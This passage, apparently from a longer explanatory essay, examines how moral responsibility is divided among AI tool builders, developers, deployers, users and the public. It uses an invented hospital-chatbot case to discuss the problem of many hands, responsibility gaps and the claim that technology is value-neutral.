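# Dividing moral responsibility between AI tool builders, deployers and the public

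## The AI supply chain and the meanings of responsibility

An AI supply chain is the network of organisations that provide the data, computing power, models, tools and services behind an AI product. Few organisations build such a product from end to end. A hospital that wants a chatbot for its patients will usually take a model that another company trained, rent computers from a cloud provider to run it, and add other suppliers' software to test its answers or block dangerous ones. If the chatbot then harms a patient, several parties have contributed, and most of them knew nothing about the patient. Dividing responsibility among them is a moral and legal question, and also a practical one for the engineers who write the testing and blocking software.

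### The parties and what they can see

A tool builder is a person or organisation that makes software to test, verify, align, filter or monitor AI systems. (Verifying a system means checking it against a precise statement of what it must do, and aligning it means making it behave as people intend.) A developer trains a model or substantially adapts one; the EU's AI Act calls the party that puts a model or system on the market a "provider". A deployer puts an AI system to work in its own service or operations. A user gives the system instructions or acts on its output. The public is everyone who is affected by AI or helps set the rules for it, whether or not they use it. One organisation can fill several roles, as OpenAI does by training a model and running a chatbot on it.

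| Party | Supplies | Decides | Usually sees | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool builder | Tests, proofs, filters, monitors | What the tool checks and what it lets through | The tool's code and its test results | Who relies on the tool, and for what |
| Developer | The trained model | Training methods; which known faults to fix before release | The model's limits and known failures | How customers will use the model |
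| Deployer | The working service | Purpose, settings, added tools, human checks | The setting and the people it serves | How the developer trained and tested the model |
| User | Questions, instructions, data | Whether to act on an answer | Their own situation | Nearly everything behind the screen |
| The public | Data; political and market pressure | Which uses to permit, through law and politics | Harms, once they come to light | Most of the chain |

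*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how knowledge is divided along the AI supply chain, so that nobody has all of it. Developers know their models' limitations but not how customers will use the models. The firms that adapt a model for a particular trade shape it for the settings where harm happens, yet they are often smaller and less skilled than the developer. The organisation that deploys the model understands its own purposes best, but may not know about a fault that someone found two steps earlier in the chain. Some suppliers keep what they know about faults to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons, while others don't know that they have created a risk. A risk can also arise from the combination of components and appear only when they are run together.

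In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical case in which harm results from combining two companies' products. A hospital uses one company's software to transcribe doctors' dictation and another company's model to estimate which patients are at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An update improves the transcription overall but makes it slightly worse on a few medical terms in certain accents. The errors enter the patient records that the sepsis model uses, and doctors respond more slowly to some high-risk patients. The company that makes the sepsis model may not know that the transcription company exists.

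Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what a party can see of its supply chain. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with, but may be unable to find out about anyone further off. System prompts, the standing instructions that an organisation gives a language model before any user's message, show how close this limit can be. Each organisation in a chain can add a prompt that significantly changes the model's behaviour, but *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each can see only the prompt it added.

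Hopkins and colleagues class tool builders that offer services such as monitoring as intermediaries, which plug into other companies' work and typically have no direct contact with end users. Someone who publishes free code may have no customer to ask. Yet AI products depend heavily on such code. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) cites a count of more than 130 outside libraries beneath Caffe and 97 Python modules beneath TensorFlow, both common machine-learning frameworks. Researchers showed that a flaw in one of these components, the numpy library, could crash TensorFlow applications that depended on it.

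### The size of the chain

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, tried to chart the whole network from public documents. They started with 36 large model makers, including OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral AI, and ran Google searches that paired each name with words such as "partnership", "investment" or "licensing", one month at a time from November 2022. A language model then extracted from each page the team could collect who supplies, funds, owns or works with whom. The data run to October 2026 and cover more than 13,000 documents and about 9,700 organisations. For most of the analysis, the team dropped names that appeared fewer than three times, which left 4,520 organisations and about 37,000 ties.

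The extraction seems fairly reliable. When the team compared 50 randomly chosen ties with their sources, 45 were right on every point checked. Four sources could no longer be checked, and in one case the language model had labelled an established relationship as proposed.

The network is also very uneven. The best-connected tenth of companies account for about 80 per cent of the recorded ties, and Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have the most connections. Some of this unevenness comes from the method, since a search that begins with large model makers will mostly find them and their partners. Cen and colleagues acknowledge this bias, and also that their data rely on English-language pages and omit private deals.

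The bias matters a good deal for tool builders. The map covers organisations, including firms that sell tooling and evaluations, but not individual people. A volunteer who wrote a popular safety filter would not appear in it. A hospital's use of the filter probably would not either, because a free download involves no partnership or press release. The figure of 9,700 therefore gives a fair idea of the scale, but little information about small contributors.

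### An invented case: the hospital chatbot

Suppose a hospital offers its patients a chatbot that tells them when to seek care. The developer who trained the underlying model found in testing that it tends to underrate urgent symptoms when people describe them casually, but released it without fixing this. A volunteer wrote an open-source filter to catch dangerous advice before it reaches users and put it online for free. The volunteer had never tested the filter on Portuguese and did not say so publicly. The hospital chose the model, installed the filter, wrote the chatbot's instructions and opened the service in all the languages its patients speak. It did not arrange for a nurse or doctor to review the answers.

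One night a patient, writing in Portuguese, casually mentions pressure in the chest. The chatbot advises rest and a visit to the family doctor in the morning. The filter does not block the advice, and the patient follows it and suffers permanent heart damage.

### Four senses of "responsible"

The question of who is responsible for an injury can mean several things. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) follows the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart in separating causal responsibility, role-responsibility, legal liability and moral responsibility.

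A party is causally responsible for an outcome if it was a cause, even if it was not the sole or most important one. Porter and colleagues suggest a test that lawyers call NESS, under which a party's conduct counts as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the result. The hospital easily meets this test, since a nurse's review would have saved the patient despite the weak model and the failed filter. The developer meets it too.

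The volunteer's causal role is harder to identify. The same advice would have reached the patient if the filter had never existed, so it is odd to say that the filter caused the injury. The volunteer can only have contributed by not warning about Portuguese. That omission was a cause if the hospital would have responded to a warning by limiting the chatbot to other languages or having someone check the Portuguese answers, and we can suppose that it would have. If the hospital never read documentation, the omission would have made no difference, however careless it was.

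Role-responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. The hospital has a duty of care to its patients whatever software it buys. Porter and colleagues propose criteria for judging whether it is reasonable to give somebody a role. The role should be clearly described, suit the context, be something the party can carry out in practice, and not conflict with the party's other duties. Nobody gave the volunteer a role, and it is debatable whether publishing a safety tool for strangers creates one.

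Legal liability means that a court can punish a party or make it pay compensation. Negligence is the most common ground of civil liability in common-law countries such as England and the United States. To prove it, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a harm within the scope of that duty.

Moral responsibility has a weaker form, which Porter and colleagues call attributability, and a stronger form, accountability. A party is responsible in the weaker sense if the outcome was its own doing, so that it is fair to ask for its reasons. It is responsible in the stronger sense if it also deserves resentment, blame or a demand for an apology.

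These senses depend on one another. Causation is necessary for liability and for moral responsibility, and a breached duty or standard is necessary for blame, but neither is enough alone. An AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but according to Porter and colleagues it cannot be liable, because no legal system treats it as a person, or blameworthy, because it cannot choose to act otherwise. Any blame in the hospital case therefore falls on people and institutions rather than on the chatbot.

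### Looking back and looking forward

Liability and blame are backward-looking because they concern something that has already happened. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to see that something does or does not happen, and most role-responsibility is forward-looking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) makes the same distinction for groups. A group's forward-looking responsibility concerns what it should do to remedy a harm and prevent it from recurring. Philosophers disagree over whether this duty belongs to those who caused the harm or to those best able to act.

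A party can have a duty to prevent further harm without being to blame for harm already done. On the morning after the injury, the hospital can switch off the chatbot, the developer can start on a repair that would protect every other customer, and the volunteer can add a line to the filter's documentation. None of them needs to wait for a finding of fault. A second hospital that uses the same filter has harmed nobody, but it has a duty to check its own service once it hears about the injury.

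### When blame is fair

The usual conditions for blame are a causal contribution, control, knowledge and some wrongdoing. Control means that the party could have chosen otherwise in practice, for instance because it was not under duress. Knowledge means that it was not acting in ignorance and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Porter and colleagues define wrongdoing as a failure to meet a moral duty or a generally expected standard of care.

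The hospital had more control over the service than anyone else. It didn't know about the model's weakness or the filter's gap, but it could have asked about them or tested the service with a few questions in Portuguese. The developer knew about the weakness and could have fixed it or warned customers. Its best defence is that it could not foresee this use, which is plausible for a general-purpose model but much less so if the developer sold the model to hospitals. The volunteer controlled a line of documentation and had no say in what the hospital did. The patient was hardly at fault for following advice from their own hospital.

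The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* explains that philosophers disagree over whether the knowledge condition for blame requires actual awareness of doing wrong or only the capacity to become aware. The volunteer knew that the Portuguese tests were missing but may never have imagined a hospital relying on the filter. If blame requires actual awareness, the volunteer has close to a full excuse. If the capacity is enough, somebody who publishes a filter for dangerous advice could have worked out that people in danger might depend on it. Requiring actual awareness also has an uncomfortable consequence, since a party in the supply chain could stay innocent by not asking questions.

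Responsibility in the supply chain will often be a matter of degree. Cobbe and colleagues argue that some suppliers do not meaningfully affect the outcome, and that those who do are neither equally responsible nor responsible for the whole chain. The group as a whole may even meet the conditions for blame when no single contributor does, which philosophers call the problem of many hands.

The hospital case therefore leaves two questions open. Can the people who build safety and verification tools treat those tools as morally neutral and leave responsibility to whoever uses them? And how should tool builders, developers, deployers, users and the wider public share responsibility for what an AI system does?

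## How responsibility gets lost among many contributors

The problem of many hands began as a question about governments. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that so many officials contribute to a government's policies, in such different ways, that it is hard to tell who is morally responsible for the results. He was among the first to state the problem, according to *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* (2023). The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996. According to Cobbe and colleagues, she pointed out that computer systems usually come from groups or organisations rather than individuals, and may contain parts that others developed. She also noticed that software vendors claimed ownership of their products while denying accountability for them as far as they could.

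Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology, and his colleagues defined the problem of many hands in publications of 2012 and 2015. According to a review of the 2015 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the problem occurs when it is reasonable to hold a group morally responsible for an outcome, but not reasonable to hold any individual in the group responsible for it. This lack of individual responsibility must also be morally troubling, which depends on why we want to assign responsibility. If the aim is to compensate a patient, it may not matter that nobody is to blame, provided somebody pays, but it matters a great deal for preventing the next injury that nobody has a duty to act.

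In the hospital case as told so far, it is reasonable to blame the hospital, however many others were involved, because it could have tried its chatbot in Portuguese before offering it to Portuguese speakers. But responsibility may still get lost inside the hospital, when we ask which manager, doctor or technician should have run the test. With small changes to the story, it would also get lost among the organisations.

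### How a gap opens

Sometimes each contributor's fault is too small to account for the harm. Suppose the developer had mentioned the model's weakness deep in a technical document, the volunteer had written that the filter worked best in English, and nurses had reviewed a sample of the chatbot's answers every week. Everyone could have done somewhat better, but nobody did anything that would normally deserve more than a complaint, and the patient's heart was still damaged. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, argued that even after a thorough search for culprits, the harm can be greater than all the blame they deserve combined.

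This reasoning assumes that blame should add up to the size of the harm, which is debatable. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), gives the example of a self-driving car whose software speeds up when the sensors detect a brief gap in the fog. The owner has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip poorly on wet roads. Neither choice alone would have caused a crash, but together they do. Kiener holds both the engineer and the owner answerable for the whole crash because each helped cause it, although one may deserve more blame than the other. On this view, a party that contributed little may deserve less blame but is still answerable for the whole harm.

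Thompson advises describing the outcome more precisely. It may be impossible to find one person responsible for "the environmental harm" of an oil spill but quite easy to find the person who skipped a safety check. Similarly, "heart damage" is not obviously the responsibility of any one of the three parties, but the failure to try the chatbot in Portuguese is.

Knowledge can also be split. In the hospital case, only someone who knew about the model's weakness, the gap in the filter's tests and the patients' languages could have seen the danger clearly. Thompson observes that people who know about a defect often lack the power to fix it, while those who could fix it may not know about it. He doesn't accept ignorance as an excuse if it was deliberate or negligent. Nor does he excuse managers who failed to foresee a particular mistake if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were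 likely. A hospital that gives patients a language model should expect some bad answers, even if it can't predict which ones.

Third, a gap can arise when each party relies on another. The developer may have expected customers to test the model for their own purposes. The volunteer may have expected anyone who installed the filter to check it, and the hospital may have installed it so that it wouldn't have to check every answer. Hopkins and colleagues describe the result as a "nobody's fault" environment. With few standards of practice and poor records along the chain, each participant can plausibly blame somebody else.

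In Thompson's account of the 2007 financial crisis, rating agencies played a role much like that of a safety tool. Investors, banks and governments relied on the agencies to judge how risky securities were, but the agencies gave their highest rating to some of the riskiest ones. Some of the agencies' analysts knew they were giving high ratings to nearly worthless securities. Rating such products brought in almost half of Moody's revenue in the year before the collapse. The comparison fits a company that sells safety tests to known customers much better than it fits the volunteer, who earned nothing from the filter and didn't know who depended on it.

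The excuse of reliance often comes with another, that somebody else would have done the same. The volunteer could say that without this filter, the hospital would have installed another with the same fault. Thompson replies that if this excuse works for one person, it also works for every possible replacement, so nobody is ever responsible. He therefore counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other sufficient action.

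Finally, harm can come from an interaction that nobody designed. A teaching case in TU Delft's *The Problem of Many Hands* concerns a new fire-resistant material. One person studies its atomic properties, another designs firefighters' clothing with it, a fire brigade director hires the designer, and a cleaner washes the clothes. The material turns out to cause cancer when it touches washing powder, and the cleaner dies. The course concludes that none of the individuals can be held responsible.

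That conclusion seems too generous. People wash work clothes, so it would be fair to ask the designer whether anyone had tested the material with detergent. The same applies to a version of the hospital case in which every component works as intended. Suppose the developer trained the model to speak gently to avoid frightening patients, and the volunteer built the filter to catch bluntly worded bad advice, so gently worded bad advice gets through. Neither supplier could easily have noticed this, but the hospital combined the two products and could have tested them together. A real responsibility gap remains only if no reasonable test would have revealed the problem. Such cases may be fairly common, since Cobbe and colleagues warn that statistical guarantees for separate components may not hold once they are combined, and that different teams may have tested their components against different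 threats.

### How far each firm can see

How far ignorance excuses a party depends on what it could have found out. Cobbe and colleagues try to explain why this is often not much with the idea of an "accountability horizon", the limit of what a party can see of its supply chain. In the chains they describe, data pass from one organisation's system to the next, while each organisation controls its own part. In one of their examples, a company sells universities exam-monitoring software that uses Amazon's facial recognition. A university knows the software company and may learn about Amazon, but it probably cannot identify anyone who supplied or labelled images for Amazon.

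Faults pass along the chain more easily than information does. If the facial recognition works badly for some groups of people, the monitoring software inherits the problem, and the university may not find out until something odd happens. Even then, it may struggle to tell where the fault arose or what it can do about it. Amazon will know little about the rooms, cameras and students involved. The participants can also vary from one use to the next, because one system's output may determine which system receives the data next. In such cases, the full list of contributors is clear only once there is a result.

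Many laws and policies rely on risk assessment, but Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many supply chains no single party knows enough to do it properly. The assessor has to know both how a system was made and how people will use it. Similarly, a firm that doesn't know who may later demand an explanation can't easily decide what records to keep.

They do suggest ways to extend the horizon. Engineers could track data as it moves between organisations, and suppliers could check who their customers are and what they intend, as banks must. Suppliers could also monitor their services for misuse. But customer checks and monitoring extend the horizon by only a step or two. Documents that describe a single model or dataset are of limited help, because much of the missing information is about the connections between organisations.

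Cobbe and colleagues make a conceptual argument and did not measure how much of the supply chain real firms can see. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, goes further and suggests that it may be impossible to say which firm, or even which combination of firms, caused a given output. That may be true of a long chain that changes with every request, but it is hardly true of the hospital chatbot, which has only a few components. How much a firm can see also depends partly on its effort and bargaining power. A large hospital group can refuse to buy a model until the developer discloses its known faults, while a small clinic will usually have to accept the standard contract.

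### The gap that learning machines create

The problem of many hands can arise even with a simple product such as washing powder. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different problem, the responsibility gap. As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) summarises his argument, manufacturers have traditionally been responsible for defects in their products, but a machine that learns may behave in ways its manufacturer could neither foresee nor control. On this argument, society must either ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the things they do.

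Matthias's responsibility gap can arise with a single contributor. If a doctor trains, tests and runs a chatbot alone, and it fails in a way that no reasonable test could have revealed, perhaps nobody is to blame. The original hospital case is different, because the developer knew about the model's weakness.

In practice the two problems often occur together. Krook notes that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, may act simultaneously on the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the output of other agents. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) goes further and argues that the AI responsibility gap reduces either to the problem of many hands or to a question about whether collectives can be responsible agents. The solitary doctor is a counterexample, but a minor one, since hardly anybody builds an AI product alone.

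### Whether the gaps are real

Some philosophers think there is no responsibility gap to fill. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), John Danaher sets out Daniel Tigard's argument for this view. If we can trace responsibility for a machine's action to a human, then that human is responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, then nobody is a fitting target, and it was a mistake to demand someone to hold responsible. The second half of this argument will not satisfy the patient, who may accept that nobody deserves blame and still want to know why the hospital offered the service.

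Kiener responds to the responsibility gap by arguing that AI produces too much responsibility rather than too little. By responsibility he means answerability, an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused or helped to cause it and had a prior obligation to guard against that type of harm, even if they were not at fault. His model is the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The driver did nothing wrong, but it would be appalling if he told the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care.

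Kiener lists the people behind a self-driving vehicle, including software engineers, testers, interface designers, safety consultants and users. Most of them will have contributed something and had some duty to guard against accidents, so most are answerable. But questioning everyone is not feasible, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

Whether Kiener's argument applies to tool builders depends largely on his second condition. He assumes that everyone involved in developing and using AI has an obligation to guard against the usual risks, which is plausible for a tester employed by a car company. His argument clearly covers the developer and the hospital, but it may not cover the volunteer, whose duty and causal contribution are both in doubt.

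Critics can also object that answerability is not blame, and that a gap in blame remains. Kiener asks in response what blame would add once people reliably answered for what they had done, and he allows for blame if their answers reveal a fault. His response works well for honest accidents, but less well where a party has a strong commercial reason to answer vaguely.

There is also evidence that some gaps come from a reluctance to assign responsibility. Thompson notes that the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to assign individual blame. One of its chairs later explained that a list of "bad actors" would have blown the commission apart. Yet according to Thompson, a close reader of its report can identify, by name or position, many people who knew about weaknesses and had the power to act. Contracts can have a similar effect. Cobbe and colleagues describe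 AI suppliers that reserve the right to change or withdraw a service at will and disclaim legal accountability for the results of its use. *No One to Blame* (2026) sorts the causes of AI unaccountability into nine categories, covering gaps between organisations as well as the portrayal of AI as inevitable or too complex to govern.

Reluctance to assign responsibility is only part of the explanation. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees (2017) studied decision procedures in which no single person dictates the outcome. They proved that, for a large class of situations, such a procedure can guarantee that somebody is always responsible only if it allows different people to be responsible for different features of the outcome. Applied loosely to the hospital, the developer might be responsible for the weak model, the volunteer for the missing warning and the hospital for the lack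 of review, while nobody is responsible for the injury as a whole. Even a group that is willing to assign responsibility may have to accept either this kind of division or the possibility that nobody is responsible.

### What engineers count as their job

If reluctance is part of the explanation, it matters what people in the chain think their job is. For *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*, Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers from industry, open-source projects and universities. Under responsible AI guidelines, engineers are supposed to consider how their systems might cause harm. Widder and Nafus wanted to know what happens to such questions when engineers assemble a system from many existing modules, and the modules pass through many hands before they become a product.

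The participants often felt that the guidelines' questions were outside their agency, capability or responsibility. In a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder says engineers may not know, for example, how others collected a dataset upstream or how people downstream will use the finished system. Lack of power and lack of knowledge are recognised excuses, at least when they are genuine. But "It isn't my responsibility" is a claim about roles, and it is convincing only if the engineer can say whose responsibility it is.

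Modularity makes that claim easy to believe. Engineers build software from self-contained parts so that they can use a part without understanding its insides, which saves a lot of work. But "I don't need to understand that component" can easily become "I don't need to worry about it". Cen and colleagues interpret the study as showing that people take responsibility for the components under their direct control and may ignore harms elsewhere in the chain. Widder and Nafus also find that scale, reputation and attention to customers influence which ethical work gets done. Some of the remaining work goes to low-status staff, and some goes undone because engineers each believe it belongs to the next or previous person in the chain.

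Interviews with 27 people can show how engineers reason but not how common that reasoning is, and what people say in an interview may differ from what they do at work. The interviews also predate ChatGPT (Widder and Nafus posted a first version of the study in September 2022), so they can't show whether engineers who now delegate much of their coding to AI agents see their responsibilities differently.

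An earlier interview study, *This is Just a Prototype* (2020), found a similar pattern among software developers in startup-like settings. They felt most responsible for practical matters such as finding bugs and meeting project goals. One described responsibility as reporting and keeping the project on schedule. The developers raised ethical concerns as the interviews went on, but they considered these irrelevant during development and did not change how they worked. Ignorance can't be the whole explanation, since they had thought of possible problems. Startup-like teams may be unusual in this respect, because a maker of hospital equipment could hardly dismiss such concerns by saying its product is only a prototype.

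Widder and Nafus conclude that ethics checklists are too demanding of engineers in one respect, because they are written as if someone could see and control the entire system. They prefer the scholar Lucy Suchman's idea of "located accountability", in which engineers start from the relationships they actually have, inside and outside the supply chain, and ask what obligations follow from them. The volunteer can't vouch for a hospital's service, but can tell everyone who downloads the filter which languages it was tested in.

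### Proposed repairs

Thompson proposes forward-looking duties. Besides finding who caused the last failure, an organisation should appoint people to look for flaws in its structure and get them corrected. If these overseers neglect the task, everybody will know whom to blame, even if many people contribute to the next disaster. The overseers need to be independent enough to resist pressure and knowledgeable enough to recognise a problem. Thompson illustrates the need for independence with the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill. The US agency that regulated offshore drilling was also responsible for promoting it, and the government later split the agency into three.

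Thompson himself raises several objections. People usually learn how an industry works by spending years in it, so the best-informed overseers may be the least independent. Appointing them also adds to the number of people involved, and the overseers may need overseers of their own, and so on without end. He prefers several bodies at the same level, each with its own task, to a hierarchy of supervisors. AI supply chains add another difficulty. A hospital can appoint a doctor to oversee its chatbot, but neither the hospital nor the developer has the authority to appoint an overseer for the whole chain. That would require a law or a contract signed by every party.

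It is also unclear who should get each duty. A natural suggestion is whoever is best placed to prevent the harm, but the Notre Dame review objects that this party might have something more valuable to do. The volunteer is probably the best person to test the filter on Portuguese, but might protect more people by spending the evening repairing a fault that affects every language.

*Find the Gap* (2024) defends a more general shift from blaming people for the past to practices that make them act more responsibly in future. This would suit a chain of contributors in which nobody behaved very badly. But by itself it offers little to the patient who is already injured, so Kiener's duty to explain would be a useful addition.

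Another proposal is to distribute duties through a fair procedure. Neelke Doorn's chapter in the 2015 book by van de Poel and colleagues draws on the political philosopher John Rawls. People with different moral theories may still agree on particular judgements, and involving them in designing the procedure should help them find a division they all consider fair. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022) uses Rawls differently, arguing that, under certain conditions, a person is responsible when an institution has fairly assigned the responsibility to them.

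According to the Notre Dame review, agreement may not always be possible. People who disagree about what fairness means may also disagree about which divisions of responsibility are fair, and there may be no division they all accept. The participants also have to find each other before they can agree. EU data protection law expects organisations that jointly control personal data to agree on who does what, and Cobbe and colleagues question how this can work when the organisations may not know of each other. Even if the developer and the hospital did meet, they would probably not invite the volunteer or the patients.

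*Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (2019) distinguishes two meanings of collective responsibility. It can mean that every individual in a set bears some responsibility, which leaves open how much each one bears. It can also mean that a collective agent, such as an organisation, is responsible as a unit, which is more controversial. Thompson thinks we can fine an organisation or condemn its behaviour without settling whether it is a moral agent. But he worries about holding only organisations responsible, because then the careless manager and the employee who warned everyone are equally guilty or equally excused.

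The hospital and the developer each have managers, money and procedures, so it makes sense to hold them responsible as organisations. The supply chain has none of these, and its members share no aim. According to *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* (2018), a random collection of people is not a further entity that could bear a responsibility distinct from that of its members. Van de Poel and colleagues allow that a group without a common aim can be collectively responsible if it is reasonable to expect its members to organise to prevent harm. In the hospital case, each party would then have a duty to help the others coordinate, for instance by running or using a shared channel for reporting faults. The volunteer could meet most of that duty with a public page where users report what the filter missed.

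## Whether a tool can be morally neutral

The volunteer could reject even that modest duty by saying that a filter is only a tool, and that whoever installs it decides whether it does good or harm. Many people think about technology this way. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, quotes the linguist Noam Chomsky, who reportedly compared technology to a hammer that can build a house or crush a skull, and the mathematician Hannah Fry, who wrote that GPS began as a way to launch nuclear missiles and now helps deliver pizzas.

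The "only a tool" defence conflates three claims that need separate arguments, because someone can accept one and reject the others. The first is that an artefact, meaning a thing that people make for a purpose, has no moral values of its own. The second is that makers are not responsible for what other people do with their products. The third, which people who offer this defence often assume, is that an engineer can build tools without taking sides on any moral or political question.

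Philosophers have mostly debated the claim about objects, which they call the neutrality thesis. In Heyndels's strict version, technological artefacts necessarily do not embody moral values. The word "necessarily" makes the thesis easy to refute, because one counterexample is enough, even an imaginary one. But a counterexample does not settle the question for other artefacts, so proving that gas chambers are not neutral does not show whether a filter is.

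### The case for neutrality

In 2014, the philosopher Joseph Pitt published an unusually explicit defence of the thesis that tools are morally neutral. He defines a value as an endorsement of a preferred state of affairs that motivates people to act. A bridge doesn't endorse anything, so on this definition the values belong to the people who order, build and use it. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), quotes Pitt's challenge to anyone who disagrees, which is to find the racism in the drawings of a low bridge that a planner ordered for racist reasons. The drawings give the height of the bridge and the depth of the roadbed, but nothing about either number identifies it as racist.

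Pitt also argues that even if artefacts embody values, they embody so many that saying so tells us nothing. He says this is the version of neutrality he defends most seriously. *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts* (Costa and Andrade, 2024) describes his example of the football stadium at Virginia Tech, his own university. The university's president may see the stadium as a source of prestige, and the players may see it as a route to a professional career, while other people may think it contradicts what a university is for. It would be arbitrary to pick one of these as the stadium's real value.

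The filter seems to fit this description. The volunteer wrote it to protect people, the hospital may have installed it to avoid lawsuits, and a government could adapt it to block criticism.

But much of this depends on how Pitt defines a value. If values are motives, objects can't have them by definition, and Pitt himself says that winning the argument this way would be too easy. Miller suggests instead that a value is any basis for ranking some states of affairs above others. For Heyndels, a value is the thing people endorse, such as safety or fairness, rather than their endorsement of it. Both definitions leave open whether an artefact can embody a value.

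### Values in the design

The most famous counterexample comes from *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1986), which describes some two hundred overpasses on Long Island, New York, a few with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Relying on a biography of the planner Robert Moses, Winner argued that Moses built them low to keep out twelve-foot buses, and with them the poor and black passengers who might have ridden to the public beach. Some historians dispute the evidence. Even a hypothetical bridge built for this reason would refute the strict thesis, but the dispute matters a lot to anyone who cites the bridges as proof that real engineers behave like this.

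Winner also describes the manufacturer Cyrus McCormick II, who in the 1880s spent about $500,000 on moulding machines that made worse castings at a higher cost. He bought them to break the moulders' union, and abandoned them after three years, when they had done so. Pitt could accept this account and reply that the purpose was McCormick's rather than the machines'. A foundry with no union might have bought the same machines just to make castings.

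Winner's example of the tomato harvester is harder to dismiss, because nobody seems to have meant any harm. Researchers at the University of California developed the machine, which cost more than $50,000 and so suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and an estimated 32,000 jobs had disappeared by the end of the 1970s. Winner concludes that the harvester embodies a social order. A more cautious conclusion is that its size and price favoured large farms whatever anyone intended. This case is more relevant to tool builders than that of a machine meant to break a union, because few builders have that kind of aim.

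Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes look for values in an artefact's function. Miller reports that they compare a sea dyke with a knife. A knife's function is to cut, which may or may not serve some further good. A dyke's function is to protect people from floods, which is hard to separate from the value of safety. Safety tools therefore make it harder to defend the claim that tools are neutral. The volunteer's filter resembles the dyke, because its whole function is to keep dangerous advice away from people. A general-purpose theorem prover, which checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises, is more like the knife.

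Michael Klenk objects that if the designer's intention fixed an artefact's value, that value could never change, however people later used it. Heyndels answers by counting users' purposes as well. By most accounts, Alfred Nobel did not intend dynamite for killing people, but that use helps explain why people kept making it.

Miller tries to show how values can be read from the object itself. He proposes that an artefact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and has those features for no other good reason. He applies this to Eric Katz's study of the Nazi death camps. Their furnaces had extra chambers to speed up the burning and did not keep the ashes of different people apart, which makes no sense in an ordinary crematorium. This also answers Pitt's question about the drawings, because under this principle the height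 of a bridge is evidence of racism if it keeps out buses and has no other explanation.

In most engineering there is another explanation. A low bridge may be cheaper to build, and people may have failed to test a filter on Portuguese because they were indifferent to Portuguese speakers or just short of time. Miller offers his principle as a sufficient condition rather than a necessary one, and applying it gives a clear answer mainly in flagrant cases.

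Pitt's fallback position is that all human decisions involve values, so it is trivial to say that decisions about technology do. Miller replies that technology is special because it lasts. The builders of the New York subway could have made it accessible to disabled passengers, but doing so now would mean digging much of it up. In 2016, computers from the 1970s with eight-inch floppy disks still controlled the US nuclear arsenal. Organisations hesitate to replace such systems, partly because nobody remembers why the old code does what it does. Pitt could answer that what lasts is the effect of an old decision, not a value inside the machine. Either way, the maker has a reason to take care early. The volunteer could correct the filter in an evening, but a hospital that installed it two years ago may still be running the old version.

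### How tools change what people do

In an article for IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of new technology, John Danaher explains another argument against neutrality, by the philosopher David Morrow. Morrow counts a technology as neutral if its bad effects come only from people with condemnable preferences, or from decent people acting in ignorance. He points out that technology makes some acts easier, and that this can lead decent people into trouble. For example, modern fishing equipment makes it easy to catch more fish than the stock can replace. Each crew has an ordinary wish to earn a living, and together they destroy the fishery.

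Danaher doubts that the crews are so innocent, because a fisherman who understands the problem and keeps overfishing deserves some blame. The bad result would then come from blameworthy choices. He also notes that the effect can work in the other direction, since cheap monitoring makes it easier to enforce a fishing agreement.

Morrow's argument fits the hospital chatbot better than the stories about bridges do. A free filter makes it cheaper to run a medical chatbot safely, or at least in the belief that it is safe. A hospital that would otherwise have paid nurses to review the answers may decide that the filter is enough. If many hospitals do this, the filter could reduce total checking even though everyone involved means well. Danaher's doubt applies here too, because a hospital ought to know that filters miss things. But the volunteer could have worked that out as well. At a small clinic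 that could never have afforded the nurses, the filter may be the patients' only protection.

Some philosophers go further and hold that a tool changes its user. Peter-Paul Verbeek writes that a gun makes whoever holds it a potential gunman. Miller carried an M-16 rifle during about three years of non-combat military service and says it felt like a heavy broomstick. He contrasts this with the memoir of Geoffrey Canada, who felt like a superhero when he carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx. Given such different experiences, an argument based on how a tool feels will mainly convince people who have felt the same way.

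### What survives

Heyndels agrees with the critics that technology can be value-laden, but he thinks Miller's objections to Pitt fail. He reconstructs Pitt's argument from two premises: that if artefacts embody values, we must be able to identify those values empirically, and that we cannot.

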